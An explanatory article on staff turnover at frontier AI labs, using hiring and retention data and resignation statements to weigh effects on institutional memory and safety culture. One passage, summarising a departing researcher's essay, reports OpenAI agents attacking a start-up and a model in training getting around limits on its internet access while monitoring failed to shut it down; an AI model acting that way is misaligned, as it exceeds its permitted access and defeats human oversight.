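# Staff turnover at frontier AI labs and its effects on institutional memory, safety culture and hiring

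## The labs, their departures and the terms used to discuss them

Staff turnover at frontier AI labs is the departure of founders, executives, researchers and other employees from the companies that train the most capable general AI models, and the hiring of their replacements. Every fast-growing industry has turnover, but in AI it gets unusual attention because many of the people who left, particularly from OpenAI, had worked on making the technology safe, and some said as they left that their employer was neglecting that work. Because the labs largely police themselves, outsiders have reason to care whether the people who wrote a lab's safety promises are still there when keeping them becomes expensive.

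Six companies account for most of the departures in the news. OpenAI, which began in 2015 as a non-profit and makes ChatGPT, has the most, and three of the other five have a founder who came from OpenAI. Anthropic makes the Claude models and presents itself as the lab that puts safety first. Google DeepMind, under Demis Hassabis, builds Google's Gemini models and built AlphaFold, a system that predicts the structure of proteins. Meta, the owner of Facebook, runs a "superintelligence" group under Alexandr Wang. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, makes the chatbot Grok, and some reports now call the company SpaceXAI. Mira Murati launched the start-up Thinking Machines in early 2025, a few months after leaving her post as OpenAI's chief technology officer.

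These companies hire from the same small pool of researchers. Axios, in *AI's talent wars have a loyalty problem*, described them as a single connected ecosystem in which rivals invest in one another, rent from the same cloud providers and hire the same people back and forth. Lilian Weng, who led safety work at OpenAI, left in November 2024 and co-founded Thinking Machines. In the summer of 2026, she was reportedly returning to OpenAI.

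A few people matter so much partly because few researchers have ever made the main design decisions for a large training run, which ties up a great deal of expensive computing power. What labs pay gives a rough idea of how much they value this experience. In 2024 Google struck a deal with the start-up Character.AI, reportedly for $2.7 billion, that brought back Noam Shazeer, a co-author of the 2017 paper behind most of today's language models. He left for OpenAI less than two years later, according to Search Engine Journal's *Google Loses Two Top AI Researchers To OpenAI & Anthropic*. Shares in Google's parent company fell 5% to 6% on 22 June 2026, after a second prominent researcher, the AlphaFold leader John Jumper, had announced a move to Anthropic. The departures may not fully explain the fall, since the stock had held up in the days after the Shazeer news and market reports also cited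 worries about AI spending.

### Turnover, memory and know-how

Turnover means people leaving an organisation and others replacing them over a given period. A departure can be voluntary, as when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, or forced, as when OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. It can also be individual or collective. People who leave together keep their working relationships and can start again elsewhere as a functioning team, as Anthropic's founders did. A far bigger collective exit nearly happened in November 2023, when more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees signed a letter threatening to resign unless the board did.

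Counts of departures miss people who change roles within a lab. Aleksander Mądry ran OpenAI's Preparedness team, which tracks catastrophic risks from new models, until July 2024, when the company moved him to work on reasoning. His successor, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, gave up the job within a year and became, in his words, "an intern" on a healthcare team. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* covered both moves. The Preparedness team lost its leader twice, although each man stayed at OpenAI when he changed jobs.

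Institutional memory is what an organisation knows from its own past. Staff carry some of it in their heads, and the rest is in documents, routines and tools. Someone who sat through last year's argument about whether a model was safe to release, for example, can tell newcomers how it went. OpenAI tries to manage institutional memory in its Safety Advisory Group, a committee whose leaders serve one-year terms. A spokesperson told Obsolete that the rotation was meant to balance "continuity of knowledge and expertise" with fresh perspectives.

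Tacit knowledge is the part of know-how that people use without having written it down, and often could not fully write down if they tried. Suppose that an engineer watches the error curve of a training run, sees a bump, and knows from having seen many such bumps that this one will pass. Her notes might record that she let the run continue. They probably won't let a new hire make the same call next time. The Shazeer deal hints at how much of this there is in AI: the 2017 paper had been public for seven years, and Google still wanted the man. (It may also have wanted to keep him away from competitors, so the whole price can't be put down to what he knew.)

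A lab loses both institutional memory and tacit knowledge when people leave, but documents protect institutional memory much better. When David Robinson left OpenAI in the autumn of 2026, he had overseen the safety reports for 12 launches of frontier models. The company still has the reports, but unless somebody else remembers, it no longer knows why the drafters worded a finding as they did or which test result they argued over for a week.

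### Safety culture

The phrase "safety culture" comes from the nuclear industry. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group (INSAG), which advises the head of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), introduced it in 1986 in its report on the Chernobyl accident. People in the industry used it more and more without a settled meaning until INSAG defined it in the IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) as the characteristics and attitudes of an organisation and the people who work there that put the safety of a nuclear plant ahead of everything else and ensure that safety issues get "the attention warranted by their significance". ICRPaedia's *Safety culture* (2019) reproduces the agency's 2016 wording, which refers to "protection and safety" and no longer mentions nuclear plants.

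INSAG saw two components in safety culture: the framework that management sets up and the way staff at every level respond to it. An AI lab can have the framework without the response. It can publish a careful document listing the risks it tests for and the thresholds at which it will act, while its staff run the tests mechanically or too hurriedly to think about the results. In a lab with a good response, an engineer who discovers on the evening before a launch that a colleague set up a test for dangerous capabilities wrongly might report it at once, because she expects thanks and not trouble, and the lab might then delay the launch. INSAG wanted nuclear operators to say openly that safety overrides production and project schedules where necessary.

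INSAG also tied safety culture to staffing, and so to turnover. It wrote that a plant needs enough experienced people to do safety work without "undue haste or pressure", and staffing policies that let competent people advance through the key posts. It predicted that everyone in the industry would answer "But this is what we do already", so it added an appendix of questions about practices an observer could see, rather than trusting organisations' impressions of themselves.

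People leaving AI labs have adopted these terms. Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team on controlling superhuman AI, wrote on resigning in May 2024 that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Robinson went further and argued that advanced AI needs safeguards like those of nuclear power and aviation. An OpenAI spokesperson replied, in The Indian Express' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’*, that the company pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Both could be right, because in INSAG's scheme the company's reply concerns what management does, while much of Robinson's complaint concerns attitudes, above all an optimism that staff can fix problems as they come up.

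INSAG's concept of safety culture only partly applies to AI labs. INSAG put national legislation at the top of its scheme and assumed a regulator with staff, funding and real powers. No American AI lab answers to a comparable regulator, so safety at a lab has to depend more on internal culture than INSAG intended for a power plant.

### The main departures, 2020 to 2026

- 2020–21: Dario and Daniela Amodei leave OpenAI with a group of colleagues and start Anthropic. The siblings left in 2020, according to the Observer's *OpenAI Is Rapidly Losing Senior Members to Rival Anthropic* (2024).
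- 17 November 2023: OpenAI's board dismisses the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it, in the words of the announcement by OpenAI (2023).
- 22 November 2023: OpenAI announces Altman's return, as Gordon reported in *Sam Altman returns as OpenAI CEO* (2023). The formal reinstatement followed on 29 November, according to Metz (2023), in *Sam Altman is officially reinstated as OpenAI’s CEO*.
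- April to August 2024: Daniel Kokotajlo leaves OpenAI in April and Leike and the chief scientist Ilya Sutskever in May. By late August Fortune (2024) could name eight more, among them the co-founder John Schulman.
- October to December 2024: the policy adviser Miles Brundage, then Weng, then the policy researcher Rosie Campbell leave OpenAI.
- 2025: Meta spends heavily to recruit researchers for its superintelligence group and hires the chief executive of Sutskever's start-up, Safe Superintelligence. Several of the recruits soon left again, Axios reported.
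- 9 February 2026: Mrinank Sharma, head of safeguards research at Anthropic, resigns. Zoë Hitzig leaves OpenAI the same week over its advertising plans and two co-founders leave xAI, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026).
- 18 June 2026: Shazeer announces that he is leaving Google for OpenAI. Jumper's announcement follows within days.
- 12 July 2026: news breaks that OpenAI's head of safety, Johannes Heidecke, is leaving during a wider leadership shake-up, in PYMNTS's *OpenAI Safety Boss Resigns in Latest Executive Departure* (2026).
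- 8 September 2026: Coxon resigns from Anthropic. Nairametrics' *Anthropic researcher quits, warns AI labs are ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026) gives the date as 9 September.
- Week of 28 September 2026: OpenAI dismisses three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. The company and the researchers give conflicting reasons in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).
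- October 2026: The Atlantic publishes an essay by Robinson on why he has just resigned from OpenAI.

### Who leaves, why they leave, and what changes afterwards

Commentary on these events often conflates who leaves, why they leave, and what changes at the lab afterwards. NDTV's *Is AI A Danger To Humanity?*, a typical example, lists nine people who left OpenAI or Anthropic, most of them with a public warning, and concludes that the resignations "are not random". Because the list consists mostly of people who gave warnings, it can't show how common such warnings are among departing staff in general.

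The names of people who leave are mostly public, but they aren't enough to establish selective exit, in which safety-minded staff leave at a higher rate than their colleagues. Measuring that requires knowing how many people of each kind worked at the lab and how many stayed. People who compile lists of safety departures have no reason to include someone like Peter Deng, a vice-president of product at OpenAI who also left in 2024. Job titles are also an imperfect guide to who is safety-minded. Coxon, who gave one of the bleakest warnings, had spent three years on pretraining, the stage at which a model acquires most of its abilities, rather than on a safety team.

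The evidence for why people leave is mostly their own statements, and their reasons vary. Leike and Schulman left OpenAI three months apart, and both went to Anthropic to work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Leike blamed OpenAI's priorities, but Schulman said that a lack of support for alignment research was not his reason. Sharma wrote that "the world is in peril" and that he had seen how hard it is to let values govern actions, but gave no specific reason for leaving. Weng said that being a co-founder of Thinking Machines was taking a toll on her health. Axios found that researchers also move for money, computing power and influence over what a lab builds. Dario Amodei has reportedly worried that some of Anthropic's recruits come for the pay and not the mission.

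A person's stated reason for leaving is more credible if they risked or gave up money by leaving or speaking out. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and they stood to lose their shares if they refused. Kokotajlo refused. Others presumably signed, so we can infer little about whether people who left quietly in those years were content. Coxon left two months before part of his Anthropic equity was due to become his to keep. That is a good reason to think he meant what he said about the labs, though it doesn't show he was right.

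What changes after a departure is the hardest of the three to establish, largely because of the order of events. PC Gamer's *Shifting corporate priorities, Superalignment, and safeguarding humanity* reports that Campbell named the dissolution of OpenAI's AGI Readiness team as one of her reasons for leaving. That change came before her exit, so her exit cannot have caused it. Candela stepped down at about the same time as OpenAI put its safety governance under a single committee, spread the preparedness work over several teams, and published a new version of its safety framework, which he had helped to prepare. Any effect of his stepping down on OpenAI's practice would have to be separated from the other changes management was making that spring. Effects can also be slow to appear. Shazeer's exit made no difference to how Gemini behaved that week, and if it weakens Google's research, outsiders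 might see the result only in models released a year or more later.

Exits are a poor measure of how much OpenAI changed in November 2023. "We didn't lose a single employee", Altman told staff in a message that OpenAI published on his return. That was roughly true, since the senior researchers who had resigned in protest came back, but of the four directors who had dismissed him, only Adam D'Angelo kept a seat on the board. Altman's message thanked 17 of the company's leaders by first name, and at least five of them (Murati, Weng, Brundage, Leike and Schulman) had left by the end of 2024. The crisis may have pushed some of them out, though Schulman said he wanted to get back to hands-on technical work.

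## How many people leave and how many are new

The best public estimates of annual staff turnover at AI labs come from two firms that collect public information about people's careers and count who has joined and left. Headcounts from the press and a stock-market filing can be used to check some of the results.

### Joining and leaving

The more recent figures come from Zeki Data, a British data company that in August 2026 compiled public information on 20,900 people in research and advanced engineering roles at 10 companies. *Google DeepMind is losing its grip on elite AI talent* (Nolan, 2026) reported the results. For every person in these roles who left Anthropic in 2025, 22 joined. The ratio was 5.7 at OpenAI and 3 at Meta. At Google DeepMind it fell from about 12 in the second quarter of 2023 to about 2 in the third quarter of 2026. Zeki also estimated that this part of the workforce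 has grown since 2022 by 152% a year at Anthropic, 97% at OpenAI and 27% at DeepMind.

So DeepMind is still adding researchers faster than it loses them. A falling ratio of hires to exits can result from slower hiring as well as more exits. The 2023 ratio may also be inflated, because Google merged Brain into DeepMind that April, and Brain researchers who updated their profiles could look like new hires.

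DeepMind has clearly lost ground as a recruiter, though. It made 49% of the research and engineering hires that Zeki recorded in Europe, the Middle East and Africa in 2022–23, and 18.6% in 2025–26. Of the people who left it in the year to August 2026, 25% went to Anthropic, 21% to Meta and 14% to OpenAI. (Current and former staff gave Nolan a mix of reasons, including rivals' pay, low morale and a turn from open-ended research to products.)

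Specialists in language models and multimodal systems made up 19.2% of the people who left DeepMind over the year but only 15.6% of those who joined. Nolan calls this a net loss, but it is a loss in share, not in number. With two people joining for each one who leaves, 100 departures would take away about 19 of these specialists and 200 arrivals would bring in about 31. DeepMind would have fewer of them only if fewer than about 1.2 people had joined for each one who left.

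### From retention to exit rates

SignalFire (2025), a venture capital firm, found that 80% of employees who had joined Anthropic at least two years earlier were still there at the end of their second year. The figure was 78% at DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. SignalFire used LinkedIn profiles, where Meta's AI staff don't appear as a separate company, so the Meta figure covers all of Meta's staff, including advertising sales.

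If the same fraction q of a group leaves every year, then (1 − q)² of it remains after two years. Setting that equal to the two-year retention rate R gives

q = 1 − √R

which comes to about 11% a year at Anthropic, 12% at DeepMind, 18% at OpenAI and 20% at Meta. People don't really leave so evenly, since many presumably wait for shares to vest, but the formula gives the right average over the two years. For comparison, SignalFire (2026) puts attrition among engineers at 12 large technology companies at about 9% a year. That newer edition has no fresh retention rates for the labs, and The Pragmatic Engineer, a newsletter for software developers, was still quoting the old ones in 2026.

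According to TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup*, the older retention rates cover people hired between 2021 and early 2023, which is a long time ago by these companies' standards. Pasricha's *The Hiring Boom at AI Companies* reports that Anthropic had only 85 employees at the start of 2023, so its 80% rate is probably based on about a hundred people. If so, its lead over DeepMind amounts to about two people. The 13-point gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is harder to attribute to chance.

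Zeki's figures allow a rough check on the exit rates calculated from the retention rates. A lab that hires r people for each one who leaves grows by (r − 1) times its exit rate, so its exit rate is its growth divided by (r − 1). This gives about 7% a year for Anthropic (152% / 21) and about 21% for OpenAI (97% / 4.7). These are close to the 11% and 18% from the retention rates, although the two sets of figures cover different staff in different years. The check doesn't work for DeepMind because Zeki's growth figure is an average over about four years, during which the ratio of hires to departures fell from 12 to 2. Depending on the ratio used, the exit rate could be anywhere from 2.5% to 27%.

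Another set of SignalFire figures conflicts with Zeki's. SignalFire's *Code, culture, and competitive edge* (August 2025) compared how many engineers companies hire with how many they lose. Mint's *Anthropic’s quiet edge in the AI talent war* gave the ratios as 2.68 hires per departure for Anthropic, 2.18 for OpenAI, 2.07 for Meta and 1.17 for Google. Zeki's ratio for Anthropic is 22, about eight times as high. If Anthropic had grown by 152% a year while hiring only 2.68 engineers for each one it lost, its yearly departures would have equalled about 90% of its starting staff, and it could not have kept 80% of its recruits for two years. An exit rate of 11% with that much growth would put the ratio near 15. Zeki's figure is therefore much more believable, but such a large disagreement is a good reason not to rely on any single ratio. Semafor's *Meta has best hiring, retention rates among Big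 Tech, study shows* (2025) similarly noted that the labs' small headcounts and short histories at the time made retention hard to assess.

In the most quoted figures from its 2025 report, SignalFire found that engineers were 8 times more likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic than to go the other way, and that the ratio between DeepMind and Anthropic was nearly 11 to 1 in Anthropic's favor. This is consistent with Zeki's finding that Anthropic is now the leading destination for people who leave DeepMind. The ratios do not show how many people moved, and 8 to 1 could mean 16 people against 2. SignalFire expected some of the imbalance because Anthropic was the fashionable new company and DeepMind had a large, long-serving staff.

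Exit rates also help in judging stories about particular teams. Zeki found that 13 of the 29 people named on the AlphaFold2 paper have left DeepMind, which Nolan describes as heavy losses. The paper came out in 2021, so the losses amount to about 11% a year, roughly what one would expect at DeepMind. SignalFire found that just over 52% of engineers at technology companies stay for four years, which implies that about 15% leave each year. The AlphaFold2 group has lost people more slowly than that, although some of them were very prominent. Meta's Llama team lost people much faster. TechRepublic reported that by August 2025 only 3 of the 14 people who wrote the 2023 paper introducing the Llama model still worked at Meta, a loss of more than 40% a year.

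### How much of the staff is new

How many people leave is only half of what decides how much experience a lab has. The other half is how many arrive, and the two combine in a simple formula. Suppose that a lab starts the year with N people, grows by a fraction g, and loses a fraction q of the people it started with. At the end of the year it has N(1 + g) people, of whom N(1 − q) were there at the beginning. The rest, N(g + q), are new. As a share of the whole staff, that is

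(g + q) / (1 + g)

Anyone who joins and leaves within the same year is in neither headcount, so the formula can ignore them.

Take Anthropic, with Zeki's growth rate and SignalFire's retention. For every 100 people at the start of the year there are 252 at the end. About 89 of the original 100 remain, which leaves 163 newcomers, or 65% of the staff. The same calculation for the other two labs gives these results:

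| Lab | Yearly growth | Yearly exit rate | Staff with under a year at the lab | The same if nobody left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 152% | 11% | 65% | 60% |
| OpenAI | 97% | 18% | 58% | 49% |
| Google DeepMind | 27% | 12% | 30% | 21% |

The last column matters most for the argument about turnover. If OpenAI had kept every employee, about half of its staff would still have been there for less than a year. At Anthropic, perfect retention would have lowered that share by only five percentage points. Growth accounts for most of the newcomers at all three labs, though exits matter more at DeepMind, where they account for nearly a third. If experienced people are becoming scarce at Anthropic or OpenAI, hiring is therefore at least as important a cause as resignations.

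The percentages are rough because the growth rates describe research and engineering staff since 2022, while the exit rates come from employees of all kinds who joined by early 2023. DeepMind's result is the least certain. If it now hires only two people for each one it loses, an exit rate of 12% means it grows by 12% a year, and its share of newcomers would be about 21% instead of 30%.

A former employee's account makes it possible to test the formula. Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who worked on OpenAI's coding agent Codex, joined in May 2024, when the company had a little over 1,000 people. A year later it had more than 3,000, and he was in the top 30% by length of service, he wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI* (2025). With growth of 200% and an exit rate of 18%, the formula makes 73% of the staff newer than he was and 27% older, which would put him just inside the top 30%. With no exits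 at all, a third of the staff would have been there before him. He rounded his headcounts, so the match can't distinguish an exit rate of 18% from one of 10%, but the formula is clearly not far off. (He had left OpenAI himself by the time he wrote, after little more than a year.)

Anthropic had about 940 employees at the end of 2024 and 5,300 on 30 September 2026, according to the share-sale filing described in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires*. Even if none of the 940 had left, 82% of the staff would have joined in the 21 months between those dates. If 11% had left each year, the share would be about 85%. The 85 people who worked at Anthropic at the start of 2023 could make up at most 1.6% of its staff today.

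OpenAI had about 770 employees in late 2023, roughly twice the 375 it had that February, Pasricha reported. By March 2026 it had 4,500 and planned to reach 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report that Reuters could not verify (The Indian Express, *OpenAI to nearly double workforce to 8,000 by end-2026*). At most 17% of the March 2026 staff could have been there when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. At an exit rate of 18% a year, the share is more likely about 11%. If OpenAI reaches its target, fewer than one in ten employees will have worked there during the dismissal, even if no one else leaves.

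New employees are not necessarily inexperienced. Anthropic's study of its employment records found that juniors had fallen from 27% to 9% of technical hires in a company that had tripled in size in a year, according to NDTV's *Entry-Level Tech Hiring Is Slowing At Anthropic. Its Report Explains Why*. Hiring managers there now look for autonomy and judgment more than for specific technical expertise. The Pragmatic Engineer found that Google and Meta were the top two sources of recruits for both Anthropic and OpenAI, and that many of Anthropic's recruits from Google had worked at DeepMind. These recruits may know a great deal about training large models without knowing why their new employer wrote its safety rules as it did.

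Many of the newcomers don't build models. Financial Express' *From AI agents to IPO ambitions*, which covers the same study, reports that technical employees fell from 61% to 56% of Anthropic's staff in a year because sales, finance and recruitment grew faster. Zeki's research and engineering roles therefore make up little more than half of the company's staff. In 2026, SignalFire found that human resources and recruiting made up 9.2% of staff across six frontier labs, a higher share than at the large technology companies.

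### What public profiles miss

Both datasets depend on people keeping their profiles up to date, and they often don't. In August 2025 TechRepublic named two engineers, Joel Pobar and Anton Bakhtin, who had reportedly left Anthropic for Meta but had not changed their public profiles. Contracts can hide departures too. DeepMind has reportedly held some researchers to non-compete clauses of 6 to 12 months, during which they draw their normal salary and do no work (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI and DeepMind are losing engineers to Anthropic*). These researchers may look like employees throughout that time. Both delays make recent exit rates look lower than they are.

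The averages also don't show who left. Zeki excludes managers and executives, so its exit counts would leave out a chief technology officer like Murati. SignalFire's retention rates include everyone, but they count a recruiter who leaves the same as a chief scientist. Neither firm reports exit rates for safety staff. LinkedIn profiles also list a departure date and a new employer, but not why the person left. French-Owen guessed that about 70% of the departures of OpenAI leaders happened because growth had drastically changed their jobs within two or three years. LinkedIn data can't confirm or refute that figure.

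Circumstances have also changed since the firms collected their data. Meta's 3-to-1 ratio dates from 2025. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Meta’s self-inflicted resignation-wave* has since described layoffs and forced reassignments there, followed by so many resignations that Meta began offering large share grants to senior engineers who were about to leave for Google, Anthropic or OpenAI.

Anthropic's staff had few chances to sell their shares before trading began in November 2026. Tiền Phong's *Mỹ*, a Vietnamese report that draws on CNN, cites Andrew Benson, whose company tracks private shareholdings, as saying that very few people leave Anthropic, because they know what they would be giving up. About 96% of the staff now hold shares worth more than $1 million. The filing allowed eligible employees to sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first day of trading and a further 35% after the annual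 results, IBTimes UK reported. Exit rates from before the listing may be a poor guide to 2027, because leaving was so expensive then.

### Whether safety staff leave at higher rates

The closest thing to an exit rate for safety staff is a 2024 count by Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. He told Goldman (2024), in *Exodus at OpenAI*, that about 30 people there had been working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can. By late August 2024, about 16 remained, so the group had lost about 14 people in roughly eight months. At OpenAI's general exit rate of 18% a year, a group of 30 would lose five or six people in a full year.

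That is strong evidence that safety researchers were leaving OpenAI unusually fast in 2024, but Kokotajlo had already left in protest, and he decided who belonged in the group. His count excludes people who worked on the safety of existing products, and it doesn't show how many new safety researchers OpenAI hired. The general rate of 18% comes from earlier years, and OpenAI's other staff may also have left faster than usual after the upheaval of November 2023. Many of the exits also followed a single event, the departure of both leaders of the superalignment team and the end of the team, so it would be a mistake to assume the same rate for later years. Kokotajlo thought the exits were not coordinated and that people were "individually giving up".

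Safety work at OpenAI may also have grown in one area while it shrank in another. French-Owen, who arrived during that exodus, found many people developing safety systems, most of them focused on practical risks such as hate speech, self-harm and help with biological weapons. Fewer worked on the dangers that Kokotajlo's group had studied, such as an AI that seeks power. A count of everyone with "safety" in their job title could therefore have risen during the months when Kokotajlo reported collapse.

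Researchers could get a better count without inside access. Zeki traced the AlphaFold2 paper's authors one by one, and a researcher could do the same for everyone who wrote a lab's alignment papers in a given year, using those who wrote its other technical papers as a comparison group. If the alignment authors had left at twice the rate of the others, that would be good evidence of selective exit.

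## Does turnover damage safety? The two main views

People who have worked at AI labs disagree about whether turnover makes AI more dangerous. Some think that a lab which loses its safety-minded staff, or hires so fast that newcomers far outnumber them, will gradually stop keeping its promises. Others think that most people leave for ordinary reasons and that a lab's teams and procedures continue without them. Commercial pressure may instead both weaken safety and drive people out, in which case the departures are a sign of trouble but do little harm themselves.

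### Three resignations

The best-known complaint came from Leike in May 2024. OpenAI had promised his superalignment team a large amount of computing power, but in posts quoted by Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, he wrote that the team had spent recent months "sailing against the wind" and "struggling for compute". His complaint was about resources and priorities, and he described a company that had neglected safety work before he left.

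Sharma's letter of February 2026, which Entrepreneur quoted, is vaguer. He wrote that it is hard to let values govern actions but didn't name a decision that had gone wrong, so nobody outside Anthropic can check the claim. Anthropic has the lowest exit rate of the large labs, so if values were losing out to other pressures there, turnover probably wasn't the main reason.

Robinson gave a much fuller argument in "I Quit OpenAI Because Its Culture Is Broken", an essay published in The Atlantic on 3 October 2026. He had led the drafting of OpenAI's current safety framework and its launch reports, and after three and a half years he was one of the company's longest-serving employees. OpenAI had about 375 people around the time he joined, so at most about 8% of its 4,500 staff in March 2026 could have been there longer.

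Robinson criticized what OpenAI calls iterative deployment, which means releasing a system, seeing what goes wrong and then strengthening the safeguards. He argued that this method almost guarantees periodic failures and that the failures grow as models become more capable, according to a detailed Chinese account of the essay, 凤凰网's *OpenAI元老的一封离职信，揭开了奥特曼最不想承认的真相* (2026). He pointed to the attack by OpenAI's agents on the start-up Hugging Face and a later incident in which a model in training got around limits on its internet access. The monitoring system alerted staff to the second incident but failed to shut the model down as its designers had intended.

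Robinson then quoted Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who had joined OpenAI's board a few weeks earlier. Christiano thought there was a real risk of catastrophically and irreversibly losing control of AI quite soon. If he is right, labs face at least one failure they can't learn from afterwards, so they have to get close to right the first time. Robinson therefore concluded that "the time for trial and error is over".

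He blamed culture rather than a particular rule. Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* quotes him on the company's "unimpeded optimism about being able to solve problems as they arise". In Financial Express' *‘Not nearly careful enough’*, he calls the recent incidents "typical of the industry, given the speed and flexibility with which people operate". The blogger thezvi went further in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, arguing that people determined to game a rule will always find a way, so no law or commitment offers any hope without a strong safety culture. That seems too strong, since a regulator with real powers can impose penalties that discourage gaming. But the argument explains why people on this side of the debate care so much about who works at a lab.

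Most of the discussion on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, questioned Robinson's motives, according to ifeng.com (凤凰网). One reader elsewhere proposed that anyone who leaves an AI company over their conscience should have to disclose how much stock they hold and how much they have sold. Robinson's wealth does affect how much he sacrificed by leaving, but it is irrelevant to whether OpenAI's shutdown mechanism worked.

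A more serious difficulty is that none of these three argued that turnover had made his lab less safe. Leike and Robinson said they left because OpenAI was careless. Showing that their departures then did damage requires a further argument, which people who worry about turnover often don't state.

### The argument, premise by premise

Put as a series of steps, it goes roughly like this:

1. A lab's safety depends partly on people who know why its rules exist and who will defend them.
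2. Those people leave faster than their colleagues, or newcomers come to outnumber them.
3. Newcomers do not rebuild the knowledge, or the willingness to defend the rules, that the lab has lost.
4. So the lab's safety commitments weaken over time, even if nobody ever decides to weaken them.

The first premise is plausible because no written rule covers every case. Suppose a safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model can give "meaningful" help to someone making a biological weapon. A model does badly on the official test but surprisingly well on a related task that the drafters didn't anticipate. Somebody has to decide whether that counts as meaningful help. A person who remembers what the drafters were afraid of is more likely to decide well than someone who has only the text, especially with a launch date a week away.

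OpenAI has already had one public dispute about why it was once cautious. In 2019 it held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse. In a 2025 statement of its safety philosophy, quoted at length in thezvi's *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, the company said that decision came from an outdated belief that powerful AI would arrive in one sudden leap. Brundage, its former head of policy research, who had worked on the GPT-2 release, accused it of rewriting its history (Fortune, 2025). He said OpenAI had released the model in stages and shared what it learned at each stage, so the release was an early case of iterative deployment, not an alternative to it.

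Early caution is a precedent for labs to be cautious now if it was a sensible way to handle uncertainty, but not if it was a mistake based on a bad theory. Brundage had already left OpenAI, so he had to make the point in public, after the company had published its version. Still, people who were there can also misremember, or remember in a way that flatters them, and OpenAI may simply have changed its mind about what the episode meant.

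In the same statement, OpenAI defends iterative deployment by arguing that the way to make the next system safe is to learn from the current one. That works only if what the company learns from one launch reaches the people who prepare the next. More than half of OpenAI's staff have been there for less than a year, so most of them can't have learned much from earlier launches at first hand. Turnover would therefore make the method that Robinson attacked work less well, unless the company writes its lessons down well and people read them.

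The second premise has two versions. One is that safety researchers leave unusually fast. Kokotajlo's count suggests this was true at OpenAI in 2024, though nobody has shown it for other years or other labs. The other is that newcomers outnumber veterans, which is much clearer and results mostly from hiring.

Exits can still matter a good deal in a fast-growing lab. About 11% of OpenAI's staff in March 2026 had probably been there when the board dismissed Altman in November 2023. At that share, a committee of ten randomly chosen employees would have about a 31% chance (0.89 to the tenth power) of including nobody who had been there. If nobody had left since the dismissal, the share would have been 17% and the chance about 16%, so exits roughly doubled that chance.

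Real committees aren't chosen at random. Senior people have usually been at the lab longer, and a lab that worries about this can make sure each committee has at least one veteran, which may be enough if the other members listen.

The third premise has the least evidence behind it. Gwern, a pseudonymous essayist, wrote that "careerists and spooks" had replaced the people who left OpenAI. He also argued that the staff who stayed had learned to keep quiet because they had seen the company threaten the shares of people who left. His second point is better, since an employee who watched that happen has a reason to hesitate before reporting a problem, whatever her motives for joining. "Careerists and spooks" is a harsh label for thousands of people, and it doesn't fit what French-Owen, the former OpenAI engineer, wrote in *Reflections on OpenAI*, that everyone he met there was trying to do the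 right thing.

However, French-Owen thought that the longer people had been at OpenAI, the more they saw it as a research lab or a non-profit working for the public good. Newer people had joined a company with a hugely popular product. This supports a milder version of the premise, that newcomers mean well but have different ideas of what the company is for. An engineer who thinks of her employer as a consumer business may treat a delayed launch as a failure, while one who joined a non-profit laboratory would see it as part of the job.

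Something similar may be happening at Anthropic. thezvi, who talks to people at several labs, finds a greater sense of responsibility among Anthropic's technical staff than elsewhere, but he reports that much of the company doesn't share it. Some people there seem to believe they will muddle through because they are better at operations than their rivals. This would fit with fast hiring having diluted the founders' attitudes, but he compared parts of the company rather than longtime staff with recent hires, so the difference could have existed for years.

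Even if all three premises are true, the conclusion also requires that the people who left had some influence while they were there. Robinson's own account casts doubt on that. Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken* reports that he felt he should have stayed and fought for a change of thinking, but that the speed of work made it next to impossible. If safety staff had little influence, their departures can't have done much damage.

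An employee can fail to change a company's culture and still do useful work within it, for instance by insisting that a safety report include an embarrassing test result. A newer replacement who is less sure of her position might not insist. Outsiders would see almost none of this influence, and even the person who had it might not think of it as influence.

Departures may also discourage the people who stay. When Campbell resigned from OpenAI in late 2024, she was troubled by how its culture had changed since many key staff had left, according to TweakTown's *OpenAI safety researcher quits amid safety concerns about a human-level AI*. This is direct testimony that departures themselves did harm, though it comes from only one person. It also suggests that each departure could make it a little harder for the next person to stay.

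### Why a lab might cope

The best-known argument that people leave for ordinary reasons is French-Owen's guess that about 70% of leaders' departures from OpenAI happened because their jobs had changed. For example, a researcher who enjoyed running a team of ten might find herself in charge of two hundred people, spend her days in budget meetings, and leave for somewhere smaller. French-Owen left for a similar reason. He had founded a company before and found it hard to be one employee among 3,000, and he said there was no personal drama in his decision.

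His figure covers leaders, not safety researchers, and it is compatible with the other view. Suppose 20 leaders left, 14 of them because their jobs had changed. If most of the other six ran safety work, French-Owen would be right about leaders in general, and the people worried about safety would be right too.

Reports of contented staff have a similar weakness, because when unhappy people leave, those who remain will be happier on average, whether or not the unhappy ones had a point. In mid-2024, Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* said that most OpenAI employees seemed happy under Altman after his return and that jobs there were still in great demand. It compared the critics to earlier conscientious objectors at Meta and Google. The critics may well have been a small minority.

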